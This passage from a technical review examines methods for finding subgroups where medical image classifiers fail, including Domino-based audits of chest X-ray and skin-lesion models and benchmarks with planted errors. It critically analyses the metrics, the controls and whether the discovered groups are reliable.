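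The best and worst clusters differed in how many films showed a chest drain, the cue that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had noticed in 2019. The model's confidence was higher in films with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Men also had drains more often than women. In one dataset, drains appeared in 23.0% of men's films without pneumothorax and 14.7% of women's. When the team made drains equally common in both sexes in the test set, the difference in AUC between men and women was no longer significant.

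The significance tests compared ten random splits of the same films, so they treated overlapping data as independent. But the explanation doesn't depend on the clusters being real, because they only raised a suspicion, which the team then tested with human-made drain labels.

The same procedure suggested a new cue for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Among sampled X-rays without the condition, ECG cables appeared in 95% of those from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among sampled X-rays with the condition, cables appeared in 50% of those from the worst cluster and 99% of those from the best. This pattern would be expected if the network uses cables as a sign of atelectasis. However, the researchers aren't radiologists, and they labelled only 100 X-rays per cluster.

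Researchers have since applied group discovery to models that outline organs or lesions. In *SEG4SEG*, Weng, Petersen and colleagues tested it on four kinds of deliberately created failure and two real ones.

### How Domino forms its groups

Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a method developed for images and other data without recorded attributes. Domino starts with a network trained on images paired with text. The best-known such network is CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. Principal component analysis then shortens each list (to 128 numbers in the original work). A mixture model divides the images into groups, and a final step searches a large set of phrases for the one that best matches each group.

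The simplified version fits the mixture by maximising

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

(Both Bissoto papers have "minimising", evidently by mistake.) Here Sⱼ is group j, zᵢ is the shortened list of features for image i, and ŷᵢ is the audited model's prediction for that image. The first factor is the group's share of all images. The second is a Gaussian distribution over the features, as in an ordinary Gaussian mixture. The third gives each group its own typical prediction, so images with similar predictions tend to fall in the same group.

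The weight γ sets how much the audited model's predictions count in grouping the images. Suppose an image's features fit two equally large groups equally well, and the model's predictions are positive for 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. If the prediction for this image is positive, the image is three times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second when γ is 1, and 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely when γ is 10.

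Features can still outweigh this because there are so many of them. If the two clouds have the same widths, the advantage disappears once the image's squared distance from the first centre, measured in standard deviations, exceeds that from the second by 22, an average of only 0.17 for each of the 128 components. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe the same problem with an earlier approach, which added each image's error to its features as one more number and often failed because the other dimensions outweighed it.

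Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 and advised users to lower it when the groups look incoherent and raise it when the model does well in all of them. Bissoto and colleagues instead plotted the performance gap between the best and worst groups, and the groups' "average purity", against γ. Average purity is the largest share that each recorded attribute reaches in any group, averaged over the attributes. They chose the γ just before purity fell sharply, which was 10 for the chest films and 50 for the skin lesions. One nearly pure group per attribute is enough for a high purity score, so the score is of little use for judging the remaining groups. The number of groups was always 15.

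The original Domino has a fourth factor, P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ, for the true diagnosis. Removing it made Domino better for auditing, because the simplified version needs only the image and the model's prediction. A hospital could assign a new patient to a group immediately and warn the doctor if the model had done badly on that group. The brain-tumour map could not place new patients because it required the correct tumour outline, and the UK Biobank map may have had the same limitation if it required each participant's true blood sugar.

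Bissoto and colleagues also fitted the groups on validation images and measured performance on separate test images. The mixture model is never given diagnoses, so it cannot form groups around individual mistakes, and the split prevents it from adapting to quirks of the test images. The worst of 15 groups will still look bad partly by chance, and the validation and test X-rays come from the same Stanford collection. The team kept all of each patient's skin images in one set, but for the chest X-rays it reports only the number of images in each set.

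### The cardiomegaly audit

The audited model detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The team trained it on 178,684 of the 223,228 films in CheXpertPlus, fitted the groups on another 22,263 and tested on the remaining 22,281. Across all test films, the model's accuracy was 0.87 and its AUC was about 0.86. Its sensitivity was only 0.47, while its specificity (the share of films without cardiomegaly that it correctly cleared) was 0.94. The table compares the 15 discovered groups with 17 metadata groups, using the ranges given in the text of the 2026 paper.

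| | Discovered groups | Metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test films | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Share with cardiomegaly | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |

The paper's detailed results differ slightly from these ranges. For example, they include an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUC of 0.91 for patients with a pneumothorax. The specificities for patients with fluid in the lungs and for those with lung lesions must be misprints, because accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, and the accuracies reported for these two groups do not.

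The team compared each group with all other films and corrected for the number of comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 metadata groups. Sensitivity differed significantly in 7 discovered groups and 6 metadata groups. Among the metadata groups, sensitivity for Black patients was 13 points above average and specificity was 5 points below. Sensitivity was 12 points above average for films taken from back to front, with the patient facing the detector. Radiologists prefer this view for judging heart size because the front-to-back view magnifies the heart.

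### A group made of positive answers

Group A5 has the largest gap, with a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.02 and an accuracy of 0.61. The model classified nearly every film in this group as positive.

Any group that contains only positive answers has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, because the model has detected every patient in it who has the disease and raised a false alarm for everyone else. Its accuracy is the share of the group with the disease. In A5, 61% of the films show cardiomegaly, which matches its accuracy of 0.61. These figures follow from putting the positive answers together, and they would be much the same for any imperfect model whose positive answers were right 61% of the time.

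An auditor could have found nearly the same gap without images or clustering. The overall accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 15% of the test films show cardiomegaly. In 1,000 such films, the model would flag about 70 of the 150 enlarged hearts and 51 of the other 850 films. Its positive predictions would be right in 70 of 121 cases (58%) and its negative predictions in 799 of 879 (91%). Sorting the films by the model's prediction produces a gap of 33 points, compared with 31 points across the 15 discovered groups.

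Doctors already know the first of these figures as the positive predictive value. An alert that a new patient belongs to A5 would therefore mean little more than that the model gave a positive answer and that about six in ten such answers are correct.

Accuracy depends on how common the disease is in a group, so Bissoto and colleagues also report AUC, which doesn't depend directly on prevalence. In A5, the AUC is 0.67, which is 0.19 lower than elsewhere. But grouping patients by their predictions itself lowers AUC, because it is harder to rank diseased patients above the others when everyone's score is similarly high.

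Take a perfectly calibrated model, for which 70% of patients with a score of 0.7 have the disease, and so on for every score. If the scores are spread evenly over a range of width w with mean m, then

AUC = 1/2 + w / (12m(1 − m))

Over the full range of scores from 0 to 1, this gives an AUC of 0.83. Among patients scoring above 0.5, w is 0.5 and m is 0.75, so the AUC drops to 0.72 even though the model is as reliable for them as for anyone else.

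In practice, too, a model's AUC tends to be lower when patients are more alike. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike. A study cited in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* found that a heart-disease model's AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age.

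A5's AUC may still be lower than its range of scores explains, but the team did not test this. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* describes a suitable comparison, between patients with the same score R:

P(disease | R = r, in the group) = P(disease | R = r, outside the group)

The best possible model that knows each patient's group satisfies this equation. A5 would be a genuine weak spot if films scored 0.7 showed cardiomegaly less often there than elsewhere. Bissoto and colleagues describe the model's confidence in A5 as "systematically inflated", but an average score of 0.61 would be exactly right for this group, and they don't compare the scores with the actual disease rate.

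The paper calls A5's AUC difference the only significant one, but the reported AUC for group A11 (0.79 ± 0.02) is also clearly below the overall 0.86 ± 0.01. Most films in A11 received negative answers, so its range of scores may be narrow too.

### Which groups survive the objection

The mixture also uses image features, so some groups may be more than collections of similar answers. The published rates allow a rough check of this. Suppose the clustering puts a share a of all positive answers and a share b of all negative answers into a group, regardless of whether the answers are right. The odds of a positive answer in the group are then a/b times what they are overall, both for patients with the disease and for those without it. A group's sensitivity therefore predicts its specificity.

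In group A0, sensitivity is 0.10, so the odds that an enlarged heart gets a positive answer are 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. This is one-eighth of the overall odds, which are 0.47/0.53, or 0.89. The odds of a false alarm should then also be one-eighth of their overall value, which would raise specificity from 0.94 to 0.99. The table shows this calculation for five groups. The ± figures are half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

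| Group and the paper's description | Sensitivity | Specificity | Specificity expected from answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: high body-mass index, males | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| A6: unknown | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.98 |
| A9: females, positive predictions, support devices | 0.59 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.91 |
| A10: positive predictions, pacemaker, back-to-front view, Pacific Islander | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.07 | 0.80 |
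| A14: support devices, unknown | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.99 |

A0 and A9 pass this check most clearly. In A0, the model misses most enlarged hearts but gives false alarms almost as often as usual, and in A9 it gives many more false alarms than the share of positive answers explains. A6 passes more narrowly, while the results for A10 and A14 could result from selecting on the answers alone. The check isn't conclusive, because the mixture received scores and not just yes-or-no answers, and a group of borderline scores would also do worse than this calculation predicts. But it is a better reason to examine A0 and A9 than their place in the accuracy ranking, where A0, at 0.89, is slightly above average.

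A0 might be the most dangerous group for patients, since the model detects only one in ten enlarged hearts there. But the evidence is thin, because the wide confidence interval implies that only about 35 films showed an enlarged heart, of which the model found three or four.

A0's description could also mislead a hospital. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors manually assess patients who fit it, but the model's sensitivity was 0.48 in men and 0.47 in patients with a body-mass index above 40, about the same as for all patients. If sensitivity were 0.10 in very obese men, and half the very obese patients with cardiomegaly were men, it would have to be 0.84 in very obese women to average 0.47. Sensitivity might be lower in men with a less extreme index, but the paper gives no figure for them.

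The description more likely captures only a tendency. The team listed any attribute whose standardised difference between the group and the other films was significant and at least 0.3. For a continuous measurement such as body-mass index, a difference of 0.3 means a random member of the group has a higher value than a random non-member about 58% of the time. For sex, it could mean that 73% of the group are men, compared with 59% elsewhere. A hospital that wanted to act on A0 should therefore use the fitted mixture to find the group's members instead of sending all heavy men for review.

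### The pacemaker group and the retrained model

The researchers consider A10 the second-worst group, after A5. They noticed many pacemakers in its films, and public labels for 200 of the test films confirmed the association. They suspected that the model was using pacemakers as a cue for an enlarged heart.

A10's accuracy is low (0.76), but its AUC is 0.87, about the same as for all films. The model ranks these patients about as well as it ranks others, but it gives more of them a score above the threshold of 0.5, so it detects more disease and raises more false alarms. A10's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is about 0.77, the highest of the 15 groups, compared with 0.70 for the whole test set. Whether A10 counts as a failing group therefore depends on the metric. A higher threshold for these patients might be all that is needed.

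To repair the model, Bissoto and colleagues retrained it with groupDRO, which minimises the error of the group that currently has the highest error, rather than the average error. They used labels for which images belonged to A10, but no pacemaker labels. The retrained model's balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

The researchers kept the pacemaker labels out of training and tuning, so this was a fair test of whether a discovered group can substitute for an attribute that nobody recorded. But the test was very small. If half of the 200 films showed cardiomegaly, the gain would amount to about six more correct answers, and the paper reports no confidence interval. Balanced accuracy for pacemaker patients also started at 70.0%, the same as for all patients, so by this measure the model wasn't doing worse on them to begin with.

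The paper also does not report how the retraining affected other patients. In UK Biobank, the repair harmed them, and Pfohl and colleagues found that training aimed at the worst-performing group rarely does better than ordinary training. Retraining with a random group of the same size would have helped show whether the labels for A10 mattered.

### Planted marks

The researchers knew the true groups in the planted test, so it doesn't depend on how A5 is interpreted. They added two marks to the chest films: bright vertical lines, and a hospital tag in the bottom-left corner. In the training and validation films, they inserted each mark with probability p when the patient had cardiomegaly and 1 − p otherwise, with p at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. In the test films, each mark was equally common in patients with and without the disease. The researchers assumed that the auditor knew about the lines but not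 the tag.

A simplified calculation shows why the hidden tag matters. With p at 0.8, each mark is four times as common in films with cardiomegaly as in films without it. Finding both marks multiplies the odds of disease by 16, and finding only one leaves the odds unchanged. If 15% of patients have the disease, a model that used only the marks would classify a film as positive when both are present and negative otherwise. In the test films, its accuracy would be 15% for films with both marks and 85% for the rest, a gap of 70 percentage points. An auditor who knew only about the lines would measure 50% accuracy with lines and 85% without, a gap of only 35 points.

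The real model also responded to the heart, so its gaps were smaller, but the pattern was the same. The clustering had no information about the marks, but it formed groups for all four combinations, and their accuracies matched those of the true groups. When p was 0.7, one discovered group matched none of the four combinations, which the team attributes to other differences between real films.

This is good evidence that the method can work when the cause is obvious. The marks were easy to see and strongly affected the predictions, so both inputs to the mixture reflected them. The 2026 paper fairly calls the experiment a sanity check, and real causes may be harder to detect.

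### The skin lesions

Bissoto and colleagues (2025) audited a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign, using SLICE-3D, a collection of about 400,000 small photographs. Among the 68,496 test images, their method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions that the model classified correctly only 5% of the time.

The group resembles A5, but the disease is much rarer here. An accuracy of 5% means the model classified about 37 of the 738 lesions correctly. Even if all 37 were benign, it must have classified about 95% of the benign lesions as malignant. Classifying every lesion as malignant would have given an accuracy of 2.3% (17/738). The weight on predictions was also five times higher than for the chest X-rays, which makes such a group more likely.

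A tool that screens for a rare cancer will normally produce far more false alarms than true ones, so a group like this isn't by itself evidence of a defect. It could still be useful if the false alarms shared a visible cause. The discovered groups aligned well with recorded lesion colour and area, but measuring performance by those attributes alone did not reveal the low accuracy. The paper doesn't describe what the 738 lesions have in common, so a dermatologist would need to look at them to find out.

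### The same films grouped with a different network

To see how much the groups depend on CLIP, the team repeated the chest X-ray audit with BiomedCLIP, a network of the same kind trained on biomedical images and text.

| | CLIP | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across groups | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.61 to 0.94 |
| Group of nearly all positive answers | A5: accuracy 0.61, AUC 0.67 | B2: accuracy 0.61, AUC 0.67 |
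| Group with many pacemakers | A10: accuracy 0.76 | B9: accuracy 0.73 |
| Groups marked by lung disease | none of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Groups marked by high body-mass index | 1 | none |
| Groups marked by older age | none | 1 |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that a network trained on everyday pictures is good enough to expose meaningful gaps. This is surprising, because Eyuboglu and colleagues had warned that CLIP probably represents X-rays poorly and had trained their own networks on X-rays and reports. But both clusterings used the same predictions from the audited model, and those predictions alone can produce a gap of about this size, so using random numbers as features might have worked nearly as well. An untrained network, which Eyuboglu and colleagues included in their comparisons on natural images, would have been a valuable control here.

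The descriptions changed much more than the gaps did. An auditor using CLIP would warn a hospital about heavy men, while one using BiomedCLIP would warn about older patients and those with fluid around the lungs. Both warnings could be true. The pacemaker group appeared both times, which is encouraging. However, people with pacemakers often have heart disease, so a group of positive answers may include many pacemaker patients even if the model ignores the device.

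A reviewer of the 2025 paper pointed out that similar gaps and purity don't show that the two networks produce similar groups. In a published reply, Bissoto and colleagues promised a more detailed comparison in later work. The 2026 paper adds the descriptions but doesn't report an adjusted Rand index or any other measure of how many films the groups share.

Other studies also find that the choice of features matters. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and Fetit ran Domino on chest X-rays with features from the image, the radiologist's report, the metadata or combinations of these. When they trained models to fail on side views, metadata features worked best, as expected, since the metadata included the view. When they instead corrupted some of the training labels, more than half of the runs with metadata features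 alone produced no valid group. *LADDER* (2024) reports that clustering images directly in the space of a network like CLIP often gives incoherent groups, and proposes starting from the audited model's own features.

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) clustered chest X-rays by how much of each image consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail, without using learned features or predictions. They argue that networks learn to ignore variations in image quality, so a latent space may not contain the irregularities that cause errors.

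They also included a control that the Bissoto papers lack, comparing their clusters with random groups of the same sizes and the same share of diseased patients, and averaging the results over 50 random seeds. For Bissoto and colleagues, the corresponding control would be random groups with the same share of positive answers. For every number of clusters from two to ten, the AUC varied more between the real clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. The objection to A5 doesn't apply, since the predictions weren't used in the grouping. However, the test films came from four collections, and the model had trained on only one. Image detail varies with a hospital's equipment, so the clusters may partly have separated the hospitals.

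### Seeds, robustness and unexplained groups

Using CLIP avoids the largest source of instability in the atrial fibrillation study because nobody retrains the network for the audit. A second team can download the same network and obtain the same features from the same X-rays. Other sources of variation remain, such as the mixture's starting point. Domino's groups can also change with γ, or when a developer retrains the audited model, because the model's predictions are an input.

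In the 2025 paper, the team ran the method with several random seeds and, for each image, averaged the accuracy of its groups across runs. This is a partial check on stability, since an image can have a very low average only if it repeatedly lands in poorly performing groups. But a group of positive answers would pass easily, because the predictions stay the same when only the clustering is rerun. The team concludes that its results were "robust and consistent" across datasets, settings and seeds, but also names robustness as a subject for future work. These results measure gaps and purity, and the worked example with severity showed that a gap can stay the same while patients change groups.

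The 2026 paper mentions neither random seeds nor repeated runs. Its groups A0 to A14 appear to come from a single fit, so readers can't tell whether a second fit would also group the 35 or so enlarged hearts in A0 together. The paper also includes no data from a second hospital.

Some groups have no explanation in the records, even though CheXpertPlus is unusually well annotated. A5 is described only by its positive predictions, which were already an input to the clustering. A6 has no strong association with any attribute. A1 and A13 both consist of side views but differ by 6 points in accuracy, and A4 and A14 both feature support devices but differ by 24 points in sensitivity. Seven of the 15 descriptions contain the word "unknown", whose meaning isn't always clear because the paper also uses it for missing entries in the records.

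Bissoto and colleagues argue that even an unexplained group is useful, because a hospital can send cases in the group to a specialist. This might well help patients in A6, where the model detects only 22% of enlarged hearts. It would also be expensive, because A6 appears to contain roughly one film in six, judging by the confidence intervals.

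## Tests with planted errors and human readers

An auditor who receives a group like A6, with poor results and no obvious explanation, would want to know the method's false discovery rate, which is the share of reported groups that aren't real failures. Researchers can't measure this rate on real data, because nobody has a full list of a model's failures. A reported group that matches no known failure may be an accident of the clustering, or it may be a failure nobody has noticed yet, which is what the auditor is looking for. To find out which, researchers would have to test the model on every meaningful subset of the data, and there are far too many.

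*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways earlier researchers tested such methods. Some measured only the size or error rate of the reported groups, but a few misclassified images picked at random would do well on that test. Others checked whether a method could find a failure they already knew about or had planted, which leaves the method's other groups unexplained.

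Plumb and colleagues built models whose failures they knew completely. Like most later researchers, they used simple shapes or everyday photographs, where planting a failure is easy and anyone can recognise the contents.

### A test with a complete list of failures

The SpotCheck test generates pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text. A standard image network learns to predict whether a picture contains a square. The pictures in each dataset vary in six to eight features, such as the colour of the square or the texture of the background. To plant a failure, the researchers choose a combination of five to seven features and give every training picture with that combination the wrong label. The test pictures keep their correct labels. The trained models were correct on about 99% of pictures outside the planted groups and almost none inside them, so they had few failures besides the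 planted ones.

The scoring starts from the overlap between a discovered group D and a planted failure T, both of them sets of images:

precision = |D ∩ T| / |D|

A group belongs to a planted failure if its precision, the share of its images that come from that failure, is at least 0.8. The method finds a failure if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the failure's images. The discovery rate is the share of planted failures that the method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its groups that belong to no planted failure.

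Suppose a failure covers 100 images. One discovered group of 50 images includes 45 from the failure, and another group of 50 includes 40. Both groups belong to the failure, and together they contain 85 of its images, so the method has found it. A group with 30 images from this failure and 30 from a second one belongs to neither and counts as a false discovery, even though the model fails on all 60.

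Plumb and colleagues compared four methods. Spotlight searches the audited model's own features for compact regions with large errors. Barlow divides the images with a decision tree, using features from another network. They tested Domino in its original form, which also uses the true labels. PlaneSpot, the team's own method, is the closest of the four to the UK Biobank audit. It compresses the audited model's features to two numbers with a tool that combines an autoencoder and t-SNE, adds the model's confidence as a third, and fits a Gaussian mixture.

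The researchers ran each method on 100 combinations of dataset and model, with one to three planted failures in each, and later on photographs:

| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The low false discovery rates are a poor guide to how many false groups a hospital audit would produce. The researchers stopped counting a method's groups once they had gone far enough down its list to cover the failures it found, and they left out the cases where it found none. Nearly every error in the tests also belonged to a planted failure, which is unusual. The heart-size model in the chest X-ray audit missed about half of all enlarged hearts, so its errors occur among all kinds of patient, and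 a clustering method has many more chances to put some of them in a false group.

### From shapes to photographs

For the photographs, the team trained models to detect animals, vehicles or furniture in COCO, a large public collection. To plant failures, the team mislabelled groups of images, such as those showing zebras or those showing elephants together with people. Of the 90 models, 65 learned all their planted failures, meaning that their detection rate was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each mislabelled group than outside it.

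The best discovery rate fell from 0.88 to 0.48, even though the researchers had lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5, which let a group belong to a failure when half its images were unrelated to it. The true rate may be somewhat higher than 0.48, because models trained on photographs probably have natural failures too, and methods got no credit for finding them. For the same reason, the researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate for the photographs.

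Domino also overtook Spotlight, partly because CLIP's training pictures were much like these. Chest X-rays resemble neither data source, so a hospital can't use this ranking to choose a method.

Some patterns held in both tests and seem likely to apply to patients. Every method found a smaller share of the failures when a model had more of them. Most methods also did worse on rarer failures. In the shapes test, each feature added to a failure's description roughly halves the number of pictures that fit it. Among the photographs, "elephants with people" was harder to find than "zebras". This is a problem in medicine, where a failure may affect only patients with an uncommon combination of illnesses.

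The methods often missed failures because they merged two of them into one group. For PlaneSpot, 57% of the images in the failures it missed were in merged groups. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten of the worst cases and found that in eight, the failures were clearly separate on the two-dimensional map, but the mixture model had not divided them correctly. An auditor who looks at the map as well as the list of clusters might therefore catch failures that the algorithm merges.

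Compressing to two numbers did no harm here. In a separate check, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.85 with two numbers, 0.86 with four and 0.53 with 16. But these pictures varied in only a few features, and the audited model had learned to respond to the planted combinations, which is guidance that an autoencoder trained on patient records lacks.

The results also depended heavily on settings. In 20 trial configurations, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.57 when it ignored the model's confidence and 0.95 when it gave confidence the best weight. Spotlight's rate was 0.49, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.48 as the researchers repeatedly doubled its minimum group size. Domino's ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on γ, the weight on labels and predictions. The researchers could pick the best setting because they knew which errors had been planted, which a hospital auditing its own model would not know. Average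 rates can also mislead, since Spotlight's two best settings both averaged 0.88 but differed in whether they found the rarer or the more common failures.

Mislabelling is also an odd way to make a model fail. Plumb and colleagues chose it because gentler methods didn't work reliably. Only 5 of 50 models learned the intended failures when they mislabelled a random 30% of a group's images, and none did when they left the group out of training. Yet scarce training data is a common explanation for failures in medicine. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that natural failures may differ from planted ones. A failure that lowers accuracy by ten points will be harder to find than one that makes the model wrong every time.

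### Domino's benchmark and its medical data

Eyuboglu and colleagues had already planted three kinds of less extreme failure, based on a survey of real ones. In the first, a type of case makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. In the second, the diagnosis is correlated with something else in the image, as pneumothorax is with chest drains. In the third, up to 30% of a group's labels are wrong. A trained model qualified for the test if its accuracy was at least ten points lower in the planted group.

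The benchmark used to test Domino has 1,235 settings. Most use photographs, but 221 use chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and 30 use EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Every dataset had a planted group on which the model failed. Domino identified that group in 36% of all settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The main measure is precision-at-10. For each discovered group, the researchers take the ten images that fit it best and count how many belong to the planted failure, then keep the result for the best-matching group. This is generous, because an auditor wouldn't know which group to look at.

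The clearest medical results come from simulated predictions whose sensitivity and specificity were both 80% for most patients and 40% in the planted group. With features from a network trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports, an average of 7.7 of the ten films were correct, compared with 7.0 for the best features learned from images alone. For the EEGs, features learned together with neurologists' reports gave an average of 7.0 correct recordings out of ten, compared with 5.3 for features from a seizure classifier. These results are encouraging, but a 40-point drop is larger than many real gaps. The X-ray network was also trained on data from other patients at the same hospital, which would not be possible at a smaller hospital without a large archive of reports.

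On the photographs, an untrained network with random weights scored about 3.4 out of ten, while CLIP scored 5.7. Part of the score therefore doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

A simple baseline sorts the test images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and reports these as the groups. It did surprisingly well, beating Domino's clustering in some comparisons on failures caused by a correlation. If a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, its false negatives will largely be pneumothoraces without a drain and its false positives healthy lungs with one, so this sorting already separates the affected groups. Such failures make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, including 176 of the 221 with chest X-rays. An auditor should therefore look through the false negatives before clustering, much as the radiologist did in 2019. Clustering helped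 most with rare cases and wrong labels, although rare cases remained the hardest for every method.

The team also checked the names that Domino gives its groups. For the photographs, the phrase it ranked first among thousands was the planted group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of failure. In three EEG settings where the planted group was young patients, it picked out reports that mentioned young age. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give a false sense of security when a model fails on groups the tool doesn't find, and they advise using it alongside ordinary evaluations.

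### Asking people what the groups have in common

When errors are planted, the tester knows in advance what the failing images share, but in a real audit somebody has to work this out by looking at them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can do this correctly. They trained an object detector on COCO without planting any errors. They then used Domino and PlaneSpot to find 20 groups of photographs each, four for each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), and made another 20 groups by randomly selecting from the model's errors.

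The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each examined 12 groups without knowing where they came from, and each group went to three participants. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs with the errors marked, described where the model did badly, and selected the photographs that fitted the description. This produced 180 descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza".

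The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description, using CLIP to suggest candidates and checking them by hand. A description was correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough matches to test 136 of the descriptions. Because the result might depend on how they searched, they repeated the check in two other ways:

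| Source of the group | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | Correct, with a different search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino came first every time, and only Domino was significantly better than random errors. PlaneSpot, which won both earlier tests, came second. The significant result is probably less certain than its p-value implies, because the analysis treated three people's descriptions of the same group as independent.

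The main check gives the closest figure here to a false discovery rate for natural failures, which is 27% for Domino. But it ranges from 11% to 47% depending on how the researchers collected the photographs. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views. For example, the model detected broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP rated most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The photographs also appear to come from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, so some of the errors that led to a description may also have been counted as evidence for it.

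The 35% for random errors is hard to interpret because some of those descriptions may have been right by luck, and there was no baseline in which people wrote descriptions without seeing any errors.

The three participants who described each group often disagreed. Their descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot produced, and all different for 30%. If three hospital auditors disagreed in the same way, they would send different patients for extra review. Johnson and colleagues suggest that clinicians might describe medical groups better than the students described photographs, because clinicians know their data. Clinicians might also disagree in new ways, which the study did not test. A hospital should at least ask several people to describe each group independently before acting on any one description.

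### Coherent groups that are not failures

People found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors. On average, about 13 of the 20 photographs in an algorithm's group fitted the description, compared with nine for random errors. Researchers call a group coherent if it is easy to describe, and many had taken coherence as a sign that a method works.

In this study, coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. The correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was 0.06, and with the size of the performance gap it was 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the algorithms' groups.

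Plumb and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose a model is right for 90% of photographs of zebras with people, so it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 such photographs. A method that looks for groups with many errors can return just those 100. The group is perfectly coherent, because every photograph in it shows a zebra with people, and the model is wrong about all of them. The auditor naturally concludes that the model fails on zebras with people, even though it is right for 90% of them.

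New data won't necessarily expose the mistake. Given 1,000 new photographs of zebras with people and their true labels, the original Domino would tend to put the model's new errors in the same group, where the accuracy would again look very low. The simplified version avoids this because it ignores the labels. With the original, the auditor has to collect every image that fits the description, including those the model got right, and measure the accuracy on all of them. Several of the students wanted a similar check and asked to see more than the 20 photographs in the group, one of them to find out "how good my label (hypothesis) was".

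The same mistake is possible with patient records. If a model misclassifies a cluster of 40 elderly diabetic women but is right about 400 others like them, the cluster is weak evidence that the model does poorly on such patients.

### Newer methods and how researchers test them

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, try to measure coherence without any labels. They link each image to its ten nearest neighbours in a learned representation. A group's compactness is the average number of those ten neighbours that are also in the group. Their method gives each image i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

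Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

Here lᵢ is the model's error on image i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much compactness counts. The weights can add up to at most a fixed share of the number of images, usually 1% or 5%. The images with the largest weights form the group.

On the public part of Domino's benchmark, 47% to 61% of the new method's ten best-fitting images belonged to the planted failure, depending on the type of failure. The range was 36% to 53% for Domino and 18% to 29% for PlaneSpot, which was the lowest. The new method also had the highest compactness, which is expected because it was built to maximise compactness.

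A group can also be compact without being separate from other patients. In the worked example, where patients are spread evenly along the severity scale, any unbroken stretch of 1,000 patients would score about 9.97 out of 10 for compactness, because only the few patients at its ends have neighbours outside it.

Yu and colleagues also tried their method on a chest X-ray model that classifies patients as ill or healthy. The model detected 45.5% of ill patients overall but 31.5% of those in the first discovered group. It correctly classified 91.0% of healthy patients overall but 63.3% of those in the second group. A small second network had learned to recognise the groups from image features alone, so the groups in the test data are not simply collections of the model's mistakes. The example X-rays from the first group were all frontal views, and those from the second were all side views. Since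 the dataset records the view, an ordinary audit by diagnosis and view could have checked for both problems directly.

Adding more films of those two kinds to the training data raised accuracy from 40.3% to 70.1% in the recorded group where the model did worst, while adding the same number of random films raised it to only 50.0%. This repair worked much better than the one in UK Biobank. However, the chosen films may have included a larger share of ill patients than the random ones, which alone would help a model that misses more than half of ill patients.

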